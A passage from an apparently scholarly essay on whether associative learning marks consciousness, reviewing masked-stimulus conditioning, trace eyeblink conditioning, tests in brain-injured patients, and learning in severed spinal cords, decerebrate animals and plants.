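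Evidence also comes from people with cortical blindness, whose eyes work but whose cortex is damaged in the area that first receives visual information. Åsli and Flaten report that Alfons Hamm and his colleagues tested a patient with this damage on both sides of the brain. After conditioning, a visual signal that had been neutral strengthened the patient's startle reflex. A weak mask cannot explain this result, because none was needed to hide the signal. But this is a single patient, and people with such damage sometimes report a vague feeling that something is there. The result fits the prediction that blindsight may leave simple learning intact while preventing unlimited associative learning (UAL), but it does not show whether UAL is prevented.

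### Gambling on hidden symbols

Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, reported that instrumental conditioning, in which a person learns which action brings a reward, does not require awareness. This kind of learning seems more likely to require awareness than fear conditioning, which changes a reaction that the body already has.

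In one experiment, twenty participants lay in a brain scanner while unfamiliar symbols appeared between masking images for 33 or 50 milliseconds. After each symbol, they chose whether to gamble. Gambling won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and made no difference after a third. Refusing to gamble was always safe. Since the participants couldn't see the symbols, the experimenters encouraged them to follow their intuition.

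By the end, participants chose correctly 63% of the time. They won £7.50 on average, whereas guessing would have won nothing. When the experimenters later showed them the symbols openly, they preferred the winning ones to the losing ones, although nobody remembered seeing any of them. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, rose and fell in line with a learning rule much like Rescorla and Wagner's.

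To check awareness, the experimenters showed two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked whether they were the same or different. Participants were right 48% of the time. The experimenters had already excluded two other people who could describe parts of the symbols and had won unusually large amounts. Seeing even part of a symbol seems to help a lot, so the result depends heavily on how good this check was.

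The awareness test might have missed enough awareness to explain the learning. As a rough calculation, suppose that people caught a useful glimpse of the symbol on 26% of trials and guessed on the rest. They would then gamble correctly 63% of the time, as the participants did. In the awareness test, glimpses would help only when people caught both symbols, or on about 7% of trials. They would therefore score about 53%, not far above the participants' 48%.

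*Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) reports a similar result with masked arrows shown for only 10 milliseconds. The arrow's direction indicated whether gambling would win or lose money. After excluding four people who could tell the arrows apart in a later test, the researchers found that the other 21 came to accept about 65% of the winning gambles and 40% of the losing ones, though only 13 of them individually showed learning.

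In a second experiment, an oval flashed on the opposite side of the screen just before the arrow and drew people's attention there. These people learned nothing. Mastropasqua and Turatto conclude that instrumental conditioning requires attention but not awareness. They admit that drawing attention away might instead have made the mask more effective. If their interpretation is correct, people in the first experiment attended to the place where an arrow was without experiencing the arrow, which matters for Ginsburg and Jablonka because they include selective attention among their hallmarks of consciousness.

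### The failures to repeat it

Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, tried to improve on the 2008 experiment and found evidence against learning. One experiment used masks. The other used continuous flash suppression, so that the hidden signal, the action and the reward could overlap in time, and replaced money with a reward that is pleasant in itself, but participants still did not learn.

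Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, checked awareness on every trial. After each gamble, participants judged whether the hidden symbol was symmetrical and said whether they had any confidence in their answer, even a hunch. The researchers discarded trials on which the participant was both correct and at all confident, about 17% of the total, and excluded nine people with too many such trials. The remaining 27 didn't learn to gamble on the right symbol.

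The researchers also recorded heartbeats, because the heart normally slows more after a loss than after a win. On trials where people had seen the symbol, the gap between beats just after the outcome was about 23 milliseconds longer for losses than for wins, compared with about one millisecond longer on the other trials. So there was no sign in their choices or heartbeats that they had learned what the hidden symbols meant.

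*Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) compared learning with visible and masked symbols. Participants learned the task easily with visible symbols, but not with masked ones. The table gives the main results. The score d′ ("d-prime") measures how well people distinguished the two signals when gambling, after allowing for any general liking for gambling. A score of zero means they didn't distinguish them at all.

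| Experiment | People analysed | Awareness check | Learning with hidden signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessiglione and colleagues, 2008 | 20 | Same or different, after training | 63% correct by the end |
| Mastropasqua and Turatto, attention near the arrow | 21 | Left or right, after training | d′ = 0.45 |
| Mastropasqua and Turatto, attention elsewhere | 22 | Left or right, after training | d′ = −0.02 |
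| Skora and colleagues, 2022 | 27 | Symmetry and confidence, every trial | d′ = 0.07; Bayes factor 0.266 |
| Skora and colleagues, 2024 | 25 | Symmetry and confidence, every trial | d′ = 0.03; Bayes factor 0.06 |

A Bayes factor of 0.266 means that the 2022 result was nearly four times as likely if people had learned nothing as if they had learned about as much as in 2008. The 2024 result was about 17 times as likely without learning as with it, although the researchers assumed a larger effect. The 2022 result counts against learning only if we expect an effect of at least 0.6. If we expect 0.45, as with the arrows, the 2022 result is inconclusive, but the 2024 result still counts against learning.

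Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) set out to follow the original 2008 design in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, a registered replication, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before anyone knew the results. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the attempt as failed and quotes its finding of "evidence for absence of unconscious learning".

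### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that some participants in the earlier experiments saw more than the checks revealed. Both of those experiments ran their checks at the end, whereas the later ones ran them while participants could still remember the trial. Participants in the arrow experiment also knew in advance what the hidden arrows looked like, so they may have found it easier to use a glimpse of one.

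But the later check may be too strict, because it counts even a correct hunch about a symbol's symmetry as awareness. If unconscious perception sometimes gives people hunches, the researchers excluded the trials on which it worked best. They reasonably regard a hunch as a conscious experience, but having a hunch that a symbol is symmetrical is not the same as seeing the symbol.

The later experiments may also have made learning too hard. The symbols were pale grey on white, and in 2022 about two seconds passed between symbol and outcome. Skora and colleagues reply that people have learned simpler associations between hidden stimuli of similar contrast, and that their 2021 experiments failed to find learning even with shorter delays. Too little practice is also unlikely to be the reason. In 2022 each person was shown each symbol 60 times, against about 40 in 2008, when learning had levelled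 off by halfway. However, the 2022 experiment found no clear evidence of learning even on trials where people did see the symbols, so it can't show by itself that awareness made the difference. The 2024 experiment can show this, because the same people learned when the symbols were visible.

The failures are more convincing than the successes, mainly because of the registered replication and the comparison with visible symbols. Most of the failures come from one group of researchers, though that group cites a similar failure by another. People might still be able to learn a little this way under conditions no one has identified.

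If people can't learn about things they do not consciously perceive, Jaynes is wrong about one of his three kinds of unconscious learning, or at least about the laboratory version of it. The failures to learn fit Ginsburg and Jablonka's view better, but they may suggest that UAL is a more demanding marker of consciousness than necessary. If even learning to approach one symbol and avoid another requires awareness, then many animals that lack UAL could be conscious, because this learning is far simpler than UAL. The evidence would then fit Romanes's view somewhat better. The presence of UAL could still be a good sign that an animal is conscious.

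However, the participants may have failed because too little information about the symbols got past the masks. In a second part of the 2024 experiment, people first learned which symbol paid while the symbols were visible, but they couldn't use this knowledge when the same symbols were masked. So the failure with masked symbols may not be specific to learning.

*Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025) extended this to habits with a version of the devaluation test. People learned, with the symbols clearly visible, which of two ice creams each of four symbols led to and whether to take it or pass. Each ice cream was worth taking with one pair of symbols and worth avoiding with the other. By the second half of training, people were right about 99% of the time. The experimenters then announced that one ice cream was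 now worth taking and the other worth avoiding, whichever symbol led to it, which changed the right response to two of the four symbols.

When people could see the symbols, they chose correctly 86% of the time if the old response was still right. If the right response had changed, they were correct only 67% of the time for symbols they now had to pass and 54% for symbols they now had to take, because habit interfered with their new goal. When the symbols were masked, the choices of the 75 people in the analysis showed no effect of either habit or goal. They tended to pass whatever the symbol was, so they were correct 56% of the time when passing was right and about 45% when taking was right.

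If habits are direct links from stimulus to response, and only goals require consciousness, masking should have removed the influence of the new values but left the habit. Instead, it removed both. Perhaps even habits require awareness of the stimulus, in which case many animals might have some awareness. Or perhaps the masked symbols affected the brain too little to trigger anything. A fair test of the UAL framework needs a stimulus that people don't experience but that still supports simpler learning, because the framework predicts that such a stimulus won't support UAL.

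### Combining senses and changing values

Ryan Scott, who co-wrote several of the reports of failed instrumental conditioning, has also reported success with a simpler kind of learning. In experiments published in 2018, he and his colleagues presented pairs of hidden stimuli, such as a spoken name and a profession on a screen. Later, participants classified a visible profession as quickly as they could. Oddly, they were slower when they had just encountered the name paired with it earlier.

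This result is a bigger problem for Ginsburg and Jablonka than fear of a hidden wallaby. They treat learning that combines the senses as a sign of global accessibility, one of their eight hallmarks, and here it apparently happened without awareness of either stimulus. Birch concludes that the experiment shows, at most, that people can learn about novel and compound stimuli without awareness. Even that may overstate the result, because linking a name with a profession is not the same as learning that the two together mean something that neither means alone. The experiment doesn't show UAL, but it weakens the case for treating single features of UAL as evidence of consciousness.

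Holding information over time may not require awareness either. *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* (2026), a study from several laboratories, concludes that people can briefly remember a stimulus they perceived unconsciously. But people who were better at perceiving the stimuli also tended to remember them better, so partial awareness is hard to rule out.

The evidence on changing values is more favourable to the framework. In attention tasks, cues that indicate where a target will appear can affect how fast people respond even if they do not consciously see the cues. But when the meaning of the cues reverses, people have adapted only if they were aware of the cues. This is close to what the framework predicts, because the unseen cues had some effect but did not support flexible learning.

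Pine, Mendelsohn and Dudai (2014), in *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates*, also changed the value of hidden symbols. On the first day, their forty participants gambled on masked Japanese characters, some of which meant a win and others a loss. On the second day, gambling on any character won or lost at random. On the third day, the participants saw the characters unmasked and chose the ones they liked. Those who had only gambled on the second day still preferred the characters that had meant a win on the first day. But a group that had taken a short test on the masked characters ten minutes before the second day's gambling lost this preference.

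The first group's persistence looks like the inflexibility expected without UAL, but people also often keep likes and dislikes they acquired consciously. The second group's results show that new training on hidden symbols can change an old preference. The first day's learning also resembles the 2008 result that later experimenters couldn't repeat, so this experiment is open to the same doubts.

Second-order conditioning would be a better test, because it is one of the features Ginsburg and Jablonka have relied on most. Birch suggests that if people turn out to need awareness for it, it might be a marker of consciousness by itself, even with simple and familiar stimuli. Animals could pass that test much more easily than UAL, and he notes that experimenters have found second-order conditioning in honeybees and even snails.

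In most of these experiments, people were unaware only of the signal. They saw the money, felt the shock or knew which ice cream they wanted. The results therefore don't show whether anyone could learn the value of an action from a reward they didn't experience, which Dickinson and Balleine's theory about feelings rules out.

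## Conditioning across a gap in time

In trace conditioning, a gap separates the two stimuli, such as a second of silence between a tone and a puff of air to the eye. The brain has to preserve something of the tone until the puff arrives, whereas if the two overlap, the nerve activity they produce can interact directly. Trace conditioning is only one feature of unlimited associative learning, and many more animals could pass a test of it alone than a test of the full set.

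Kanai, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, suggest that bridging the gap between a tone and the event it predicts is a function of consciousness. An animal hears many things in a minute, and nothing marks the tone as important when it stops. Evolution can't have supplied a circuit for every pair of events at every interval, so the brain has to select a few events to remember. They compare this selection to forming a hypothesis about what predicts what. They also cite a patient known as D.F., who could not report the angle of a slot but could post a letter through it. She failed if the light went off and she had to wait a few seconds first, although other researchers have questioned this result. The neuroscientist Christof Koch proposed a similar general test, in which an experimenter inserts a delay between stimulus and action and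 sees whether the animal can still respond correctly.

Storing a stimulus across a gap in time is weak evidence of consciousness on its own, because a tape recorder can also store a sound. Trace conditioning became a favourite marker because of an experiment on people.

### The silent film

In *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems* (Clark and Squire, 1998), healthy people and people with amnesia watched a silent film while hearing two sounds, such as a tone and a burst of static. One sound was paired with a puff of air to the eye, and the other was not. In the delay version, the sound was still playing when the puff came. In the trace version, a silence of half a second or a second separated the sound from the puff. People counted as having learned if they blinked in anticipation more often at the paired sound than at the other one. A questionnaire then tested whether they knew how the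 sounds and the puff were related, and many didn't because they had been watching the film.

Healthy people learned the delay version whether or not they knew the relation, but only those who knew it learned the trace version. The people with amnesia, who had damage affecting the hippocampus, learned the delay version normally but not the trace version.

Clark's *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems* shows results for only four people with amnesia and for groups of no more than seven healthy people. It also describes several follow-ups, including *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), in which the experimenters gave some people a demanding second task to stop them noticing the relation. These people still learned the delay version but not the trace version.

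In 2001, Clark, Squire and Joseph Manns used a single tone and asked people about the relation early in training. Among twenty people in the trace version, those who knew more blinked more at the tone (a correlation of 0.49). Among twenty in the delay version, knowledge and blinking were not clearly related (−0.13). But with so few people, the difference between the two correlations falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

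Another experiment from 2001 is more persuasive because conscious expectation and associative strength should affect blinking in opposite ways. The puff followed the tone on a random half of the trials. After several puffs in a row, people tended to expect a tone without a puff, which is the gambler's fallacy. But under a rule like Rescorla and Wagner's, a run of puffs strengthens the association. In the delay version, people blinked most after runs of puffs, when they least expected another. In the trace version, they blinked most when they expected a puff. People in the trace version had the same runs of puffs but didn't blink most after them, which suggests that the delay result isn't simply due to recent puffs making the eye more prone to blink.

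### The brain structures involved

Both kinds of eyeblink conditioning need the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and connected parts of the brainstem. Trace conditioning usually needs the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex too. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* (Franklin and Grossberg, 2016) reviews studies in which rats, rabbits and people with hippocampal damage could still learn a delay response. In some, the damaged animals learned it faster. In trace conditioning, damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent learning but spares older learning, which depends more on the cortex. Knuttinen (2001) cites evidence that a gap of half a second is enough to make the hippocampus necessary in rabbits, and a quarter of a second in rats.

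This fits Clark and Squire's explanation that trace conditioning, unlike delay conditioning, depends on declarative memory, the kind that people can consciously recall and put into words.

Franklin and Grossberg note that delay conditioning may also need the hippocampus when the puff comes long enough after the tone starts, even though the tone is still playing. According to *The little brain and the seahorse*, the hippocampus also responds to the signal during ordinary delay conditioning, even though the animal can learn without it. Perhaps the hippocampus matters when the timing is hard, whether or not there is a gap.

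Amnesia is also a problem for the idea that consciousness is needed to hold the tone in mind. People with this sort of amnesia can usually repeat a telephone number straight after hearing it, so they can consciously hold a sound in mind for longer than a second, but they still fail at trace conditioning. They seem to lack the ability to form a lasting link across the gap, which is not the ability that Kanai and colleagues' argument is about.

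### Does delay conditioning also need awareness?

Other laboratories have mostly failed to find a difference between trace and delay conditioning in whether they depend on awareness. Knuttinen also showed people a silent film, and found that both kinds of learning were associated with awareness of the relation between the stimuli. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports two experiments that used Clark and Squire's procedure and reached the conclusion in its title. In *Parallel acquisition of awareness and differential delay eyeblink conditioning*, people pressed a button when they expected the puff, and only those who came to predict it learned to blink.

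*The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, the 166-person study described earlier as a problem for Jaynes, also compared the delay and trace versions. The puff started 1.25 seconds after the start of the tone in both, which made the comparison fairer than most. Awareness was as closely related to blinking in the 82 people who had the delay version as in the 84 who had the trace version.

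At least two explanations could reconcile the conflicting results with a split between delay and trace conditioning. *Awareness and differential eyeblink conditioning* finds that people can learn the delay version without awareness when the two tones are easy to tell apart, so the results may conflict because some studies used tones that were easier to confuse. People who know a puff of air is coming may also blink on purpose, and *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* shows that such blinks are hard to tell from conditioned ones. Counting deliberate blinks as conditioned would make awareness look more important to learning than it is.

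Etemadi, Jirenhed and Rasmussen (2023), in *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning*, tried to prevent deliberate blinking by giving eleven people difficult memory and reasoning tasks during delay conditioning. None of them mentioned afterwards that the puff followed the tone. They learned more slowly than nine people who watched a television programme, but both groups ended up blinking on more than 80% of trials. Awareness was checked with a single open question, the sort of measure Lovibond and Shanks criticised. Still, a response that builds up gradually in people busy with something else looks much more like conditioning in a rabbit than deliberate blinking does.

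People can therefore probably learn the delay version without knowing the relation, although they usually do know it. Both sides of the dispute mostly agree that trace conditioning goes with awareness, and they disagree about whether delay conditioning does too. If the critics are right, trace conditioning is still as good a marker of consciousness as before, but not a distinctive one. However, Etemadi and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which awareness made no difference to how fast people learned either version.

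### Knowing a rule and having an experience

The larger difficulty is that the questionnaires tested contingency awareness, meaning knowledge of the relation between the stimuli. People too engrossed in the film to notice this relation were still having experiences, so their failure to learn shows only that trace conditioning is associated with knowing the relation. The people with amnesia were also conscious throughout, so an animal that fails at trace conditioning may be conscious too.

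Inferring from trace conditioning that a bee has experiences requires assuming that a bee that links two events across a gap knows the relation as a person does, and that knowing it this way requires experience. Hardly any animal has this knowledge if it is the kind people can state. If it is only stored information about which event predicts which, the bee may have it without being conscious.

It is also unclear whether awareness produces the learning, since both might depend on attention or on a working hippocampus. People whom Clark and his colleagues asked to predict the air puff became more aware of the relation between the signal and the puff, and learned better. Those asked to predict their own blinks were less aware of the relation and learned less well. These results fit the idea that awareness helps learning, but they also fit the idea that paying attention to the right thing helps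 both.

An experiment in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning* (Pavlov, Menger and colleagues, 2026) suggests that attention may play a role. People with their eyes closed heard a word for an animal or a piece of clothing and then felt a vibration in one hand. At first, animal words always went with one hand and clothing words with the other. Later, the pairing was sometimes swapped, and a loud noise followed each swap. Fifty people worked this out and 31 didn't, and only the fifty showed learning in their brain waves. But the two groups' brain waves already differed before the loud noises began, in a way that suggests the fifty had been paying closer attention.

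Pavlov and colleagues conclude that fear conditioning, at least as measured in the cortex, can't occur without awareness of the relation. Their task is too demanding to show this for fear conditioning in general. Neither the word nor the hand predicted the noise by itself, so people had to learn about the combination, and they had to link the vibration to the noise across about 0.8 seconds of silence. Both kinds of learning are features of unlimited associative learning, so the result is more useful to Ginsburg and Jablonka than to anyone defending a simpler marker.

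The timing of fear also differs between the two kinds of conditioning. Åsli and Flaten found that a signal strengthens startle almost at once after delay conditioning. After trace conditioning, they found the effect 1.5 seconds after the signal came on, which leaves plenty of time for conscious expectation. But an unconscious process might also produce its response only when the unpleasant event is nearly due.

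### Patients who cannot report

If trace conditioning requires consciousness, testing for it could help doctors assess patients who are awake after severe brain damage but can't communicate. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes but show only reflexes. Those in a minimally conscious state show some behaviour beyond reflexes, such as following an object with their eyes. Doctors call this state "plus" if patients also show signs of language, such as obeying a command, and "minus" if they don't.

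In 2009, Tristan Bekinschtein and his colleagues reported trace eyeblink conditioning in patients from both groups (summarised in Sangare, Munoz-Musat and colleagues, 2024, *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state*). How much the patients learned was related to how much their cortex had wasted away, and was a good predictor of recovery. Healthy volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol didn't learn.

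Sangare and colleagues devised a quicker test. A clinician touched a patient's middle finger for about two seconds, paused for about a second, and then pressed hard on the fingernail. The clinician repeated this up to three times and watched for the patient to pull the hand away at the touch. Patients who didn't pull away had the same test without the pause.

| Diagnosis | Patients | Withdrew at the touch, with a pause | Withdrew only without a pause |
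|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative state | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimally conscious, minus | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Minimally conscious, plus | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Recently emerged from that state | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Across both versions, minimally conscious patients anticipated the pain about 15 times as often as vegetative ones. This large likelihood ratio applies to the diagnosis rather than to consciousness, because the diagnosis rests on behaviour and may be wrong. Sangare and colleagues cite evidence that up to 15 to 20% of patients who seem vegetative have brain activity suggesting otherwise. They also say the response shows that a network in the cortex is working, but not necessarily that the patient is conscious.

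It may not show much learning either. After someone hurts your finger, you might pull away from any touch to that hand without having linked the touch with the pain. The study can't rule this out because it had no comparison touch that never came before pain. The researchers themselves say that the procedure isn't strictly conditioning. They had also expected vegetative patients to pass the version without a pause, since delay conditioning was thought not to need consciousness, but only one did. Three trials may be too few for the slow learning that the cerebellum supports.

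Other results are harder to reconcile with the diagnosis. Sangare and colleagues describe a study that found signs of trace conditioning in the brain waves of 8 out of 29 people in a coma after their brains were deprived of oxygen. In another study, skin and heart responses suggested that nine patients in a vegetative state had learned across a gap, and eight of them later became minimally conscious. Researchers have also reported trace conditioning during sleep and under anaesthesia, though the anaesthesia finding appears to conflict with the propofol result.

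Either these patients had experiences that nobody had detected, or trace conditioning doesn't need consciousness. Which conclusion people draw will depend on whether they already trust trace conditioning as a marker of consciousness or trust the diagnosis. Trace conditioning can't settle this by itself, because its reliability as a marker is in question.

Later recovery is only weak evidence for the first reading, because a patient with a healthier brain is more likely both to learn and to recover, whether or not they were conscious on the day of the test. In the study of pain anticipation, 9 of the 19 patients who showed the response recovered consciousness, compared with 9 of the 33 who didn't show it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sleep is a poor example of unconsciousness because sleepers dream. Coma is the most difficult case for the marker, because few doctors think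 that people in a coma have experiences, but the evidence of learning in coma comes from decoding faint patterns in brain waves.

### A test for other animals

Some researchers have taken Clark and Squire's result as evidence that honeybees and fruit flies are conscious, because these insects can also learn across a gap. In *Fishnition* (Droege, Schwob and Weiss, 2021), the philosopher Paula Droege and her colleagues argue that success at trace conditioning is not enough to show consciousness, because fairly simple mechanisms could bridge the gap in an insect. Nerve cells might keep firing after an odour has gone, for example, or a chemical might keep their connections ready to change.

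Droege and colleagues propose looking at failures to learn rather than successes. The people in Clark and Squire's experiment who missed the relation between the stimuli would almost certainly have learned it without a film to watch. Droege and colleagues suggest that they failed because they could concentrate on one task and shut out the rest, which involves both attention and consciousness. An experimenter should therefore first show that an animal can learn across a gap, then see whether an absorbing task stops it from learning. An animal without this kind of attention should learn as well as before.

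This is an improvement because it no longer counts a lingering trace in a few nerve cells as a sign of experience. It also locates the experience more sensibly. The people who failed were conscious of the film, however they interpreted the tones.

But an animal could fail under distraction without having been concentrating on anything, because when two streams of signals compete for the same few nerve cells, one may disrupt the other. Even a simple computer drops tasks when it is overloaded. Delay conditioning provides a partial control, since an animal that is merely overwhelmed should get worse at that too. Mice passed this test in one study, in which a distraction disrupted trace but not delay fear conditioning. Even so, the mice may have failed at trace conditioning only because it is harder, and Etemadi's experiment shows that a demanding task can slow delay conditioning in people.

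Droege and colleagues also accept that attention and consciousness are distinct. The test detects a kind of attention, and Mastropasqua and Turatto's experiment with hidden arrows suggests that people may be able to attend to a location without experiencing what is there. The test doesn't settle whether an animal that can ignore a tone to do a task must be conscious of the task.

A more decisive experiment would test people with a tone they don't consciously hear but that is still strong enough to support delay conditioning. The same people would undergo both delay and trace conditioning, with equal intervals and equal difficulty, and say after each trial whether they had heard anything. If they learned across the gap from a tone they never heard, trace conditioning would be a poor marker of experience. If they repeatedly learned only with delay conditioning, trace conditioning would be a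 much better marker than it is now. Åsli and Flaten describe a similar experiment, in which people came to sweat in response to tones too faint to hear after delay conditioning but not after trace conditioning. That experiment would need to be repeated with the stricter checks that overturned the earlier positive results with hidden symbols.

That would still not test a learner with no experiences at all. Experimenters could try trace conditioning on sleepers, wake them straight afterwards, and compare those who report a dream with those who report nothing. If both groups learned equally well, consciousness would seem unnecessary for this learning, though some of those who reported nothing would have forgotten their dreams. The matching experiment on bees or fish would be worth running only after that, with signals weakened until the animal could learn about them only without a gap.

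## Learning in severed spinal cords, plants and single cells

People in masking experiments are awake and sleepers may dream, so neither is a clear example of a learner that feels nothing. Plants, single cells and spinal cords cut off from the brain are better candidates. If these can learn, then learning happens in things that almost nobody thinks are conscious, and finding it in a bee should only slightly raise the probability that the bee is conscious. The size of that increase depends on what exactly the plants, cells and spinal cords can learn.

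### A method for striking out evidence

G. J. Mason and J. M. Lavery turned this argument into a method in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, which asks how anyone could tell whether fish feel pain. They list what four groups of subjects can do and refuse to count any of it as evidence of feeling. They write that a fish could do everything on the list and be "no more sentient than a potato". The groups, whose initials spell SPUD, are spines disconnected from brains, plants and protozoa, unaware humans, and decerebrate mammals and birds, which have lost the cerebrum and nearby structures such as the thalamus but keep the lower brainstem.

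The assumptions behind these groups are that consciousness needs a nervous system, that in an animal with a brain it needs the brain, that in a mammal or bird it needs the cerebrum, and that people who report no awareness of a stimulus have none. Mason and Lavery acknowledge that all of these are open to challenge.

They also divide instrumental conditioning into two kinds. In the simpler one, reward or punishment changes the form or timing of a response the animal already makes. In what they call true operant learning, the animal learns an arbitrary action, meaning that a trainer could have taught it a different one.

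| Ability | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Pavlovian conditioning | Paramecia, spinal cords, decerebrate cats and rabbits, sleeping people | Struck out |
| Some trace conditioning | Decerebrate guinea pigs, sleeping people | Struck out |
| Changing an existing response | Spinal cords of rats and cats; decerebrate rats, ferrets and pigeons | Struck out |
| Learning an arbitrary action | No convincing case | Survives |
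| Acting on a stimulus after a delay | People with blindsight can reach around an unseen obstacle, but not after a two-second wait | Survives, for some tasks |
| Reporting an inner state | Unaware people say they are guessing | Survives |

Animals can do something like the last of these. Experimenters have taught rats to press one lever after receiving a drug that causes anxiety and another lever without it. When these rats met a cat, they chose the drug lever. Decerebrate pigeons can also use a signal to guide their pecking, so Mason and Lavery would ask for more than 90% accuracy and let the animal decline to answer when unsure.

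The method is stricter than it needs to be, since a trait that some non-conscious things share can still be evidence of consciousness. Some abilities also remain candidate signs of consciousness mainly because few people have looked for them in these subjects. Mason and Lavery found hardly any attempts to teach arbitrary actions to decerebrate animals, and none with isolated spinal cords. They do cite one failure, in which decerebrate rats didn't learn to get out of a water tank by climbing onto a platform, though rats that had lost only the cortex did.

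### The headless cockroach

Jaynes's cockroach leg example comes from an experiment that the biologist Adrian Horridge published in 1962. He wired up headless insects in pairs. The first insect got a shock whenever its leg dropped below a certain height. The second, its yoked control, got the same shocks at the same time, wherever its own leg was. He then tested each insect separately, giving it shocks based on its own leg position. The insects that had been first in their pair held the leg up better and got fewer shocks than the controls.

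In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church pointed out that the two animals in a yoked pair can differ even if neither learns anything. Suppose a shock keeps a sensitive leg up for ten seconds and a sluggish leg up for one. The first insect in each pair gets another shock as soon as its leg drops, so either kind of leg stays up nearly all the time. But a sluggish insect yoked to a sensitive one gets a shock only every ten seconds, so its leg is up for a tenth of the time. Averaged over many pairs, the first insects therefore keep their legs up longer and appear to have learned.

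Church's point seriously weakens comparisons made during training. It matters less for Horridge's later test, because sensitive and sluggish insects should be about equally common in both groups. Even then, a comparison of only two groups can't show whether insects in the first group learned something or the shocks harmed those in the second.

### Rats with severed cords

James Grau's laboratory in Texas adapted Horridge's procedure to rats with spinal cords severed in the upper back. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes the apparatus. The rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging, and a wire taped to one paw touches salt water when the leg is extended. This completes a circuit that shocks a leg muscle, making the leg flex. Over half an hour, rats that get a shock only when the leg is extended keep it flexed for longer and longer, but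 yoked rats don't.

The researchers added a third group that had never received a shock. According to *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training*, when all three groups later got shocks that depended on leg position, the trained rats learned faster than the unshocked ones, and the yoked rats failed to learn. This settles the doubt about Horridge's design, at least for rats, because it shows that the training helped and that the uncontrollable shocks also did harm.

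Grau, Hudson and colleagues report in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (2024) that six minutes of uncontrollable shock can block this learning a day later, even if the shocks were to the other leg or the tail. Controllable shock beforehand protects against the effect. Psychologists call a similar pattern in intact animals learned helplessness. If the cord feels nothing, such a pattern can arise without despair, so an intact animal that shows it has not necessarily given up.

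Part of the memory is stored outside the cord. After training, the leg stayed flexed even when Grau and colleagues numbed the cord, cut the nerve to the muscle or removed the part of the cord that the learning had required. Training had strengthened the junction between nerve and muscle. Cutting the nerve before training prevented learning, so the cord was needed at first.

Isolated cords also show Pavlovian conditioning. The neurobiologist Richard Thompson and his students paired weak stimulation of one leg nerve with strong stimulation of another. The weak stimulus came to produce a stronger flexion than it did in animals that had received the two stimuli separately. The cord learned only if the weak stimulus came first. The learned response faded when the researchers later gave the weak stimulus alone.

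In Grau's laboratory, the severed cord learned less about a signal that had already occurred alone many times or that accompanied a more noticeable one. Psychologists traditionally attribute both effects in intact animals to attention. Selective attention is one of Ginsburg and Jablonka's hallmarks of consciousness, so these results are a reason to be cautious about inferring selective attention from simple competition between signals.

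Sceptics reply that true associative learning creates a new link, whereas the spinal cord only strengthens a response that the signal already produced. Grau and colleagues answer that brains often do the same. Even the tone in eyeblink conditioning, the standard example of a neutral signal, has some power to produce a blink before training. They think different mechanisms can solve the same learning problem, and that none of them is the only true form of learning.

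The sceptics' distinction would help a defender of unlimited associative learning, but it doesn't help Romanes. Modifying an old response was enough to pass his test, so a severed cord that learns passes too, even though he designed the test to exclude it. His best defence is that the cord doesn't learn "in any considerable measure".

Nobody can prove that a severed spinal cord feels nothing. A patient who feels nothing below an injury can report only what reaches the brain, and a cord with experiences of its own would have no way to report them. But damage to the cord doesn't impair consciousness in general, and we would need much better evidence than a flexed leg to suppose that an injury creates a second conscious being in the same body.

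### Animals without a forebrain

Decerebrate animals learn more than isolated spinal cords, but it is less certain that they are unconscious. Mason and Lavery describe cats without a forebrain or midbrain that slowly learned that one tone came before a shock and another did not. When the experimenters swapped the tones, the cats learned the new arrangement too. Decerebrate rats learned to stop turning uphill on a slope when this brought a shock to the tail. Decerebrate pigeons learned to peck a key for food and to use a light that signalled whether pecking would bring food.

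A decerebrate rat also cries out, licks an injury and tries to escape, but it goes back to grooming as soon as the painful stimulus stops. Mason and Lavery quote the pain researcher Clifford Woolf, who called this "indifference". The behavior could mean that the rat has only complex reflexes, or that it feels pain but can't remember or dwell on it.

Panksepp and Vandekerckhove thought that structures beneath the cortex are enough for the simplest consciousness. Decerebration removes some of these structures along with the cortex, but it may spare part of the midbrain. Someone who accepts their view could reasonably think that such an animal might feel something, and still accept the evidence from severed spinal cords.

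### Peas that follow the wind

Jaynes failed to condition his mimosa, but Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, reported success with peas. Each seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew down one arm, and then a blue light came on in the same arm or the opposite one, depending on the seedling's group. The fan and light changed sides between sessions. On the fourth day, when the seedlings reached the fork, the experimenters gave some of them only the fan, placed to point away from where the light had last been.

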